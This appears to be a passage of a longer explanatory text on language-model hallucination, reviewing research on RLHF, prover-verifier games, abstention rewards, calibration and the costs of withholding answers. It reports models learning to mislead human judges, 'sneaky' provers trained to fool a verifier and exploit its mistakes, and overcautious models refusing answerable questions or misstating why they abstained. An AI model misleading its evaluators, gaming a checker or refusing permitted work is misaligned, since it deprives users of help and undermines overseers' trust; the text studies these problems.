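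| Training reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval of all answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The trained story model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Some of the trained programming model's faulty programs passed all three to five tests a student wrote for them. Its code was also harder to read, so students relied more on those tests.

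Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the study's code. It cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. It also left the story out of the reward model's input, so the model could reward a persuasive argument without being able to check whether it was true.

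Chandna and colleagues repeated the story task with the general reward, a newer model and full stories for both programs, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the programming task, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but they do show how convincing a wrong answer can become when the reward can't detect the error.

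A developer can instead train the checker along with the model. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. A large "prover" model writes solutions, and a much smaller "verifier" estimates whether each one is correct. They wanted the pair to have two properties:

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
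- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a similar prover that is trying to fool it.

In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier provers. The prover then trains in a "helpful" role, which rewards correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a "sneaky" role, which rewards wrong solutions that convince it. The next verifier trains on these more deceptive examples. The researchers can assign the rewards because they know all the right answers.

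For comparison, the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on. The helpful prover trained with the game produced solutions about as easy to judge as those from before training, and far more of them were correct. It was still less accurate than the prover trained only for right answers, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

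Sneaky solutions became harder to detect over the rounds, as they came to contain only a single small error in otherwise sound working. People also seemed to miss more of them, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws. In another version, they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, and it learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes. The prover's accuracy could fall below 20%. After several rounds, larger verifiers were harder to exploit. The results suggest that a designer who rewards convincing justifications needs known answers to keep the verifier reliable, and these are scarce for the questions where people most need help.

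### When a checkable justification is enough

One position is that a model's real reasons don't matter as long as a third party can check the justification it gives. Mathematicians often find a theorem through analogy or guesswork and publish only the proof. Kirchner and colleagues take this view of legible solutions, which let a reader verify an answer while ignoring how the prover reached it. They suggest that one model could reason in whatever way works best while another turns the result into a justification for people, which would not need to follow the original reasoning.

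The opposing position is that most checks are partial and let some false claims through, so trust has to rest on how the model reached its answer. A short calculation shows where each position applies. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, a the share of right answers that pass the check, and f the share of wrong answers that pass. The probability that an answer is right, given that it passed, is

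$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)f}$$

With a fixed at 0.9, the results for a good process and a bad one are as follows:

| Wrong answers that pass | Right 70% of the time before the check | Right 30% of the time before the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 98% | 89% |
| 60% | 78% | 39% |

If no wrong answer can pass, as with a formal proof of a correctly translated statement, neither p nor the model's real reason makes a difference. If 60% of wrong answers pass, as with the hurried readers in the story task, an approved answer from a bad process is still more likely to be wrong than right. The user then needs information about the process, which a faithful reason can provide.

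A reliabilist could object that an error rate measured on similar questions gives the same information without any stated reasons. Measuring an error rate is often more practical, but the result is only an average. A faithful reason can show what went wrong in a particular case, for example that the model deferred to the user's brother-in-law. Faithfulness isn't enough by itself, though, because a model can truthfully report a bad reason.

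Requiring faithfulness would sometimes be too strict for the ibuprofen answer. If the model learned (b), the claim that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril, in training and cited the leaflet afterwards, the citation is unfaithful. But the user can confirm the claim by reading one sentence of the leaflet, so blocking it would help nobody. The same is true of (a), that ibuprofen is a painkiller, if the model cites ibuprofen's own leaflet. The invented 23% in (c) fails whether or not faithfulness is required, unless the model cites a trial that the user can't open. The user then can't check the figure, so what matters is whether it came from the trial.

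Sentence (d), that the user's reading may be higher this week, is a less clear case. The user can check that it follows from (b) but not whether the model considered their dose or their other drugs. Medical advice, forecasts and legal opinions often have this problem, because they depend on many considerations and a short justification includes only a few. A claim that a long contract contains no penalty clause is hard to check without reading the contract, so a user who relies on it needs to know that the model processed the whole document.

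Some claims are about what the model did to reach its answer. If a model writes "I searched three databases and found no interaction between these drugs", an argument that the drugs are safe together would not justify the claim that it searched. The system should check this kind of claim against its record of the searches it ran, because the model's own account of them could also be made up.

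## Can a model be trained to hold back when it lacks support?

Most of the gates so far filter what a model writes without changing the model. A developer can instead train the model to write "I don't know" where it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this guessing to both the initial training on text and the tests developers use to compare finished models.

### Why training on text leads to invented facts

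Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would tend to invent some facts, such as people's birthdays, even if every statement in its training text were true.

Their proof compares writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile, because it can compute how likely it would be to write each statement. It accepts a statement as valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem is

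$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total the training text gives them. If the last two terms are small, a model that would missort 10% of the pile must make errors in at least about 20% of its output.

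The factor of two comes from how the pile is built. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but a model that accepts the error writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Rejecting valid statements also leads to errors. When δ is small, the model has to give the statements it rejects about as much total probability as the training text does. The few valid ones each get little probability, so most of the total goes to errors.

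The bound is informative only if there are far more ways to be wrong than right and δ is small. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. Ordinary training tends to produce it, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better just by rescaling some of its probabilities.

Birthdays fit these conditions well, since each person has 364 wrong dates and no pattern reveals the right one. For facts like this, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. With N training examples and a once-only share of s, the full bound for birthdays is

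$$\text{err} \geq s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. With s = 20% and δ = 0, it guarantees an error rate of about 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for a million.

The share of facts that appear only once in the text predicts errors because it estimates how often a question will concern a fact that the text never mentions, even though a model could memorise a date it saw once. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. The proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues uses the fact that training can't depend on the missing dates, so one could choose them at random afterwards without changing the model.

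Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text repeats them many times. But models have often invented references, even though books and articles are usually mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles. The 23% in sentence (c) of the ibuprofen answer is more like a birthday than a capital, because a figure for one pair of drugs might appear in a single paper or nowhere.

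### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli made a stronger claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They represent the truth as a function that gives each question one correct output, and count any other output as a hallucination. Given a numbered list of models, one can define a function whose answer to question n differs from the output of each of the first n models. Every model on the list is then wrong about infinitely many questions. More training doesn't help, because the list can include each model at every stage of its training.

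The usual reply is that a model can always abstain. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination unless it is the correct output, but it makes no false claim about the subject, so it isn't a hallucination in the ordinary sense. A program that named the capital of France and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate in that sense.

The theorem about sorting also allows a model to hold back. A model that always abstains makes no errors, and it doesn't violate the bound because its δ is close to 1. Kalai and colleagues accept that a finished model should therefore be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text. They regard hallucination as a result of training and testing rather than a defect inherent in language models.

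A defender of inevitability could answer that the program about France is useless, and that a general assistant must handle questions nobody anticipated. This is fair, but it weakens the original claim. The proof rules out a model that answers every possible question correctly, without limiting how many questions a model can answer while rarely being wrong. That number depends partly on how well the model detects gaps in its knowledge.

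### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" may score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations can score 5 or 6.

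The remedy is an old one from school exams. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If q is the probability that the answer is right, answering earns on average

$$q - L(1-q)$$

This is positive only if

$$q > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
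| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Terven and colleagues used the same rule for trivia questions, but in different units. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the situation, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. OpenAI argued in 2025 that a few extra tests of this kind would not be enough, because models will keep learning to guess as long as the main scoreboards reward guessing.

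### An experiment with four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. They wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. The safeguard has the model answer each question twice, then judge whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

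They ran the test with and without a rubric. The rubric described the penalty as the equivalent partial credit for abstaining, so a penalty of 1 became 50% credit. Each cell below gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | No rubric, L = 0 | No rubric, L = 1 | Rubric, L = 0 | Rubric, L = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
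| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model. But the share of wrong answers, which is the difference between the first two columns, fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject a safeguard that removed two-thirds of Gemini's errors. With a stated rubric, the safeguard improved every score.

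The accuracy gains in the third column are less impressive than they look, because they came from a different safeguard than the one that lowered accuracy in the first column. With no penalty, the model should never abstain under the rubric, so the researchers changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a score is negative exactly when fewer than 75% of the answers given are right. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too many questions for the stated penalty. The safeguard improved the scores at these penalties as well.

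The experiment shows what each kind of scoring favours, but it does not show whether developers would change their models in response. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold.

### Training on "I don't know"

Since stating the penalty wasn't enough, a developer might build it into training. Early methods, such as R-Tuning, trained models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a version of R-Tuning for comparison. They asked the model each training question 256 times and changed the target answer to "I don't know" if the model never answered correctly.

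R-Tuning also made the model cautious on subjects where it didn't need to be. The original model got 83.0% of school mathematics problems right, but the R-Tuned model abstained on 91.3% and got only 2.4% right.

TruthRL uses reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several answers to a question, software grades them, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. In ordinary training of this kind, an abstention gets the same reward as an error, so abstaining never raises the reward. TruthRL gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

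The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, averaged over four collections of factual questions without supporting documents. The last two columns are calculated from the reported shares of right and wrong answers.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 85% | 62% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 53% | 63% |
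| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 100% | 63% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 52% | 40% |

A model trained with R-Tuning withheld about the same share of its right answers as of its wrong ones, so its remaining answers were no more reliable than before. A model trained with TruthRL withheld about as many answers, but most of those were wrong. When the model also received documents, TruthRL reduced wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8% and raised right ones from 37.7% to 44.4%.

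Even so, the model did not learn the rule fully. It should have withheld any answer with less than an even chance of being right. But on the hardest collection, without documents, it got 8.2% of the questions right and 16.0% wrong, so about two-thirds of the answers it gave were wrong.

The reward for abstaining controls how cautious the model becomes. If abstaining earns r, answering has the higher expected reward only when the model's chance of being right, q, exceeds (1 + r)/2, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. In one set of tests with documents, models trained with these rewards abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the questions. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward, but they judged the models by subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, which also gives abstaining a score of 0. A hospital that considered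 a wrong answer three times as bad as a right answer is good might prefer the more cautious model trained with a reward of 0.5.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of answers lost when models abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can cut errors without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. But *KARL* (2026) notes that methods of this type still cause too many refusals and reduce accuracy.

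*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studies models that run their own searches and sets the reward separately for each question. It estimates the model's chance of answering correctly and gives a larger reward for abstaining when that chance is low. It also adjusts the reward during training to keep the model from responding to every question the same way.

### Training a model to state its confidence

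A fixed penalty suits only one level of caution. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the model to give an answer together with a confidence q, and leave the threshold to whoever uses it. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$y - (q-y)^2$$

The second term subtracts the Brier score for that answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the best the model can do is to state q = p, and its average reward is then

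$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

The average reward rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other scoring rules lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, earns −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, earns 0.

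Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that each came with eight paragraphs, after removing none, one or both of the two needed to answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning left an average gap of 37 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The new reward cut the gap to 3 points, while accuracy stayed about the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other question sets, the gap was 46 points with ordinary training and 21 with the new reward. A gate that relied on the stated confidence would therefore work well on questions like those used in training and much less well on others.

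This method is closely related to error penalties. Suppose a right answer earns 1 − t, an error costs t, and the model answers whenever its confidence q is above t. Averaging its score over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives

$$\int_0^q (y-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[y-(q-y)^2\right]$$

which is half of Damani and colleagues' reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at a similar reward by averaging in this way. Training a model to state its confidence amounts to training it for all levels of caution at once.

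### One model for every threshold

A user might prefer to state the required accuracy and let the model decide whether to answer. In an earlier attempt to train a model to do this, each training prompt included a random accuracy target, but the model ignored the targets. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) gives an arithmetical reason for this.

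The usual training algorithm takes a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two of four answers are wrong and two are abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0, which become −1, −1, 1 and 1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are −9, −9, 0 and 0, which become the same numbers. The size of the penalty affects the normalized rewards only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

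He and colleagues leave out the division, so a larger penalty has a larger effect. High targets could then dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%. To prevent this, they gradually shrink the rewards for high targets during training, without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

Across eight collections of questions, their 4-billion-parameter model abstained more often when the accuracy target was higher. Raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy among the answers given rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% the user had asked for.

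The results also varied greatly by subject. On school mathematics the model met every target, but on a version of SimpleQA it fell short by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for a model with ordinary training. A larger model had nearly the same problem. He and colleagues observe that errors on such questions often come from missing knowledge, which leaves the model less room to separate the questions it can answer from those it can't. The method therefore helps least with obscure facts, where the statistical account predicts the most invention and users most need help.

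### Does training to reason make models less willing to abstain?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 collections of questions that call for abstention. Some questions had no known answer, some left out necessary details, and others rested on a false premise. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that training covers.

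The reward seems a more likely cause of the drop in abstention than the reasoning. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, a right-or-wrong reward soon reduced abstention to almost zero, while the three-valued reward preserved it. Damani and colleagues' models also reason before answering, and they became better calibrated. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. If the reward is the cause, developers may be able to restore abstention without giving up the benefits of reasoning.

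Newer models differ widely in how often they abstain. The scores in the SimpleQA experiment imply that, without a rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about 33% of the questions, GPT-5 on 7%, Grok 4 on 4% and Gemini 3 Pro on 1%. All four are reasoning models, so reasoning doesn't prevent a model from abstaining often. But these figures can't show whether the problem AbstentionBench found has gone away, because many of its questions, unlike SimpleQA's, have no known answer. In the Open Data Institute's 2026 test on public services, the models tested attempted every question.

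### A good chance of being right is not the same as having grounds

The rewards for abstention and calibrated confidence teach a model to act on its chance of being right, but they don't depend on why an answer is right. In Bronder's experiments with incomplete tables, eleven answers were correct by accident, and each would have earned the full reward.

As with the lottery tickets, the odds alone can be enough to lead a model to make a claim. A model that knows nothing about someone can state that they weren't born on 3 March and be right 99.7% of the time, so even a penalty of 9 wouldn't discourage the claim.

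Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that a model's answer, once given, is either right or wrong. A probability such as 80% reflects the model's limited information or computation. In practice, it describes a group of questions that the model treats alike, and the model may group them by something other than evidence. In Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name could be enough to suppress the model's default reply that it can't answer. Training with rewards might only refine the model's use of such cues. The model would then make claims about common drugs and withhold them about rare ones, without distinguishing a documented interaction from an invented percentage.

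The best defence of these methods is that missing support usually makes a model less likely to be right, so a model that learns to predict its errors will often learn to detect missing support too. Damani and colleagues' training questions encourage this, because the model is likely to do worse when a necessary paragraph is absent. A reliabilist can add that a claim is justified if it comes from a process that makes claims only when it is usually right. An evidentialist would want a reward that depends on the evidence itself, such as GRACE's reward for judging whether the documents are sufficient.

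Another problem is that these studies mostly grade short replies as right, wrong or withheld. If a developer graded the ibuprofen answer this way, the invented 23% would make the whole reply wrong. The model could avoid the penalty by dropping only (c) or by withholding everything, including the useful warning in (b). To favour dropping only (c), the developer would have to grade each claim separately and reward the true ones that remain.

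The grader also needs a correct answer key. If the key came from a forum post that gave the 23% figure, training would reward the model for stating (c) with confidence. With a correct key, a well-trained model might leave out (c) and keep (b), but training wouldn't give the user a reason to believe (b), so the system would still need to show the leaflet.

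## What does withholding unsupported claims cost the user?

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) point out in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that a chatbot that answered every question with "I am a language model" would never hallucinate. Such a chatbot would be useless, so evaluating a gate that withholds unsupported claims requires measuring its coverage (the share of questions it answers) as well as its error rate. But coverage doesn't show whether avoiding the errors was worth losing the answers, because that depends on how much harm an error does.

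### When silence is the better choice

In OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. Each abstained on the rest. With one point for a right answer and a penalty of L points for an error, the scores per 100 questions are as follows:

| Penalty L | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Permanent silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
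| 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

With no penalty for errors, o4-mini scores highest. Once the penalty for an error exceeds about 4% of the credit for a right answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini is the best choice. Above 85%, a user would do better with a system that never answered.

Silence does so well partly because the questions are hard. SimpleQA's creators selected them to defeat GPT-4, and everyday questions are easier. The scoring also assumes that an unanswered question costs the user nothing. If each abstention costs c points, and R, W and A are the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, the score becomes

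$$R - LW - cA$$

At a penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini is better than silence if c exceeds about 0.08, but at a penalty of 3, c must exceed 1.17. Going without an answer would then have to hurt the user more than a right answer helps. Someone who can look up the fact elsewhere in a minute has a low c. A patient with no pharmacist to ask at midnight has a higher one, but an error could also do that patient more harm.

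### Right answers that the user never sees

Some of the answers a cautious model withholds would have been right. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports an experiment with questions on which a random guess is right half the time. The researchers took the questions for which models had chosen the option "Unknown", removed that option and asked again. The models then got about 66% right. They would get that score if they could reliably answer about a third of these questions and guessed on the rest.

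Abstaining can still be the right choice, even though the researchers call this a bias rather than an inability. Answering 100 of these questions would give 66 right answers and 34 wrong ones. If each right answer earns one point, the total is 32 when a wrong answer loses one point and −36 when it loses three, so a user with a lot at stake should prefer "Unknown".

When asked whether they had abstained because of their own limits or because nobody could answer the question, the models gave the second reason in at least 94.6% of cases. A user who believed this would stop looking for an answer that exists.

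Older models sometimes withheld far more. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one task of the HalluLens benchmark, a Llama 3.1 model from 2024 had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted, but declined 57% of the questions it should have answered. Filters can withhold as much. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a filter with a 90% target kept between 20% and 60% of the claims, depending on the model and the questions, and left up to two-thirds of the answers empty.

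Wen and colleagues describe studies in which models learned excess caution from examples of abstention, and training on preferred and dispreferred replies then corrected some of it. But changing the first stage of training, when models learn to predict the next word, would be riskier. Santosh Vempala, who wrote the statistical account of hallucination with Kalai, told IBM that treating "I don't know" more leniently at that stage might reduce a model's overall performance, because nobody fully understands why next-word prediction works so well.

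### Detail lost to vaguer claims

A gate can keep a doubtful claim by making it less specific. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, compare the options for a model that thinks Los Angeles is the largest city in the United States. It could write "Possibly Los Angeles", attach a confidence of 60%, or abstain. Their method would instead have it write that the largest city is on the coast, which is true of New York as well. The method has four steps:

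1. The software asks a small model the same question 100 times and groups the answers by meaning.
2. It starts with the most common answer and adds the ones closest to it. If most answers date Brexit to 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more common.
3. A larger model writes a statement that holds for every answer in the set and for none of the others.
4. Labelled questions determine how many of the 100 answers the set must include to meet a chosen error rate.

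When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the small model answered "Kiev", which was wrong. The next version, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong. The statement became true only when it covered all of Ukraine.

When the small model Llama 3 8B answered vaguely enough, it was factually correct on SimpleQA more often than GPT-4o, which gets 38.2% of the questions right. (The paper's introduction gives the small model's size as 7 billion parameters.) This result is less surprising given that GPT-4o itself wrote the vaguer statements and the graders accepted any relevant statement consistent with the right answer. Jiang and colleagues also found that the statements added steadily less information to the question as they became vaguer.

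Whether a vaguer answer is useful depends on why the user asked. "A city in Ukraine" may satisfy a curious reader but not someone looking for a birth certificate. The method also has the same weakness as repeated sampling. If a model's answers for sentence (c), the invented percentage, ranged from 10% to 30%, it could write that the interaction affects "fewer than a third" of people who take both drugs, which no source supports either. The lisinopril leaflet supports only "some people", which adds nothing to sentence (b).

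### Range lost

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model can't avoid all false statements and still be able to produce every true one. They represent the truth as an unknown, infinite set of statements that belongs to a known list of candidate sets. The model trains on true statements drawn at random from the right set and never sees a statement marked false. They then define two goals:

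- Consistency: with enough examples, the model produces only true statements that it has not already seen.
- Breadth: with enough examples, the model can produce every true statement that it has not already seen.

Avoiding false statements can conflict with covering all the true ones. Suppose each whole number, including the negative ones, stands for a statement, and either all the statements are true or only those from some lowest number upwards are. Suppose also that the lowest number in the training examples so far is −7. A model that never goes below the lowest number it has seen makes no errors, but if all the statements are true, it misses infinitely many of them, however long it trains. A model that goes below −7 makes errors if −7 is the lowest true number. The examples don't show which case holds, because they fit both.

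The general proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some training method achieves both consistency and breadth. With enough examples, the statements the model can produce, together with those it has seen, match the true set exactly.
2. For any model that writes one token at a time, a program can determine whether the model could ever produce a given statement.
3. The program could therefore compare the model's possible output with each candidate set and eventually identify the true one.
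4. But work by E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin, beginning in the 1960s, showed that true examples alone are not enough to identify the right set for most interesting lists of candidates. No such training method can exist for those lists.

Giving up breadth removes the conflict, since Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already shown that consistency alone is possible for any list whose candidates can be numbered. But if the model may miss only a finite number of true statements, the two goals still conflict for any method whose range of possible output eventually stops changing.

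The theorem gives no error rate for real systems. A model that could produce a single false statement, however rarely, would fail the test for consistency. Breadth requires every true statement, which is far more than any user needs. But the proof shows why a model trained only on true text can't be both safe and complete. To be safe, it has to give up the statements its examples don't settle, like the numbers below −7.

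If training includes statements marked false, both goals are achievable for any list whose candidates can be numbered. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as a reason to use human feedback after the first stage of training. Fetching documents when the user asks a question also falls outside the theorem's assumptions, because it gives the model evidence that its training didn't contain.

Later work has examined how much breadth a model must lose. Kleinberg and Fan Wei designed a method that eventually makes no errors and still covers a substantial part of the truth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that the loss depends on the list of candidates. For every combination of error rate and breadth, some list allows that combination but nothing stricter. It is still an open question when a model can gain breadth by accepting more errors.

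### Damaged prose

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the next one. Suppose a gate deletes (b), about the interaction, from the ibuprofen answer but keeps (c). The user then reads, "Ibuprofen is a common painkiller that also reduces inflammation. This happens in 23% of people who take both drugs." The percentage now seems to describe how often ibuprofen reduces inflammation, a claim that was not in the original answer.

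A second model can repair the text, but it may also alter the claims. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) describes a system that combines five answers into one and then has a language model smooth the result. In 100 biographies checked by hand, the smoothing step wrongly dropped five claims, changed two and added two. That is a low rate, but the two added claims were introduced after the system had finished selecting what to include, so a gate that smooths its output should test the text again.

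It is unclear how much the gaps left by withheld claims bother readers. Rubin-Toles and colleagues, whose filter removes any step that depends on a deleted one, had two language models judge whether the remaining text was correct. The models made fewer mistakes with this text than with the output of an ordinary filter. Rubin-Toles and colleagues left tests with human readers to later work.

### Delay and computing cost

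Checking takes more computation than answering. Jiang and colleagues generate 100 answers to each question before the larger model writes vaguer versions, and the gate that Hintsanen tested made about 22 model calls per question. A company can run many of these calls at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the bill. Chatbots usually display text as they write it, but a gate that checks the whole answer has to hold all of it back until the last sentence has passed.

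Wei Xing, a British academic who wrote about OpenAI's research on hallucination, argues that cheaper hardware won't remove this disadvantage, because deciding whether to answer would still take much more computation than guessing.

Methods that sample many answers take a lot of computation, but others take less. Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 3,800 examples of their own rewriting to produce vaguer claims directly. The model then followed the requested level of confidence better than it had before the training. Chen and colleagues found that small entailment programs can match the scores of much larger models. A company could also reserve the checks that take the most computation for questions about medicine or law, although it would need a reliable way to recognise those questions.

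### How people react

Nahar and colleagues tested how 599 people in the United States reacted when an AI system declined to answer questions. Each person read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. Some answers were true and others deliberately false. The system declined to answer zero, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Some groups also saw a short reason for this, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

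People were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. The table shows their average satisfaction with refusals on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Refusals in 18 questions | No reason given | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

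Giving a reason helped when refusals were rare. The smaller gain with four refusals could have been due to chance.

These reactions barely affected people's opinions of the system as a whole. After all 18 questions, people rated its competence, trustworthiness, usefulness and other qualities, and said whether they would use it again. The combined ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

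People also considered the answers no more accurate when the system sometimes refused. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't automatically take caution as a sign of discernment. But the refusals in this experiment replaced equal numbers of true and false answers, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group, and people who saw no improvement in accuracy were right. The study therefore can't show how users would respond to a system that withheld mainly false answers. The participants also hadn't chosen the questions, and nothing they cared about depended on the answers.

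Other studies that Nahar and colleagues review suggest that wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." makes people less confident in a model's answers and less likely to rely on them. In these studies, scores for factual accuracy and links between statements and sources helped people check answers. Without such help, a false answer can do harm. In one study, an AI character made up answers to 52% of the questions it had no basis for answering, and people accepted more than half of those made-up answers.

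People's preferences are therefore a poor guide to what serves them. Nahar and colleagues point out that if raters prefer a wrong answer to a refusal, training on their ratings may teach a model to guess.

### Would users leave?

The commercial argument against abstention is that users will leave a chatbot that often admits ignorance for one that always answers. Xing argues that users want confident answers to any question and that hallucinations will persist until the business incentives change. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reports that AI companies could do more to limit hallucinations but have put speed and scale first.

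Critics think this underestimates the value of reliability. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that ChatGPT would be extremely valuable if people could count on it to be right or admit it didn't know. But no current system is that reliable, and a chatbot that abstains often and still makes mistakes is harder to sell.

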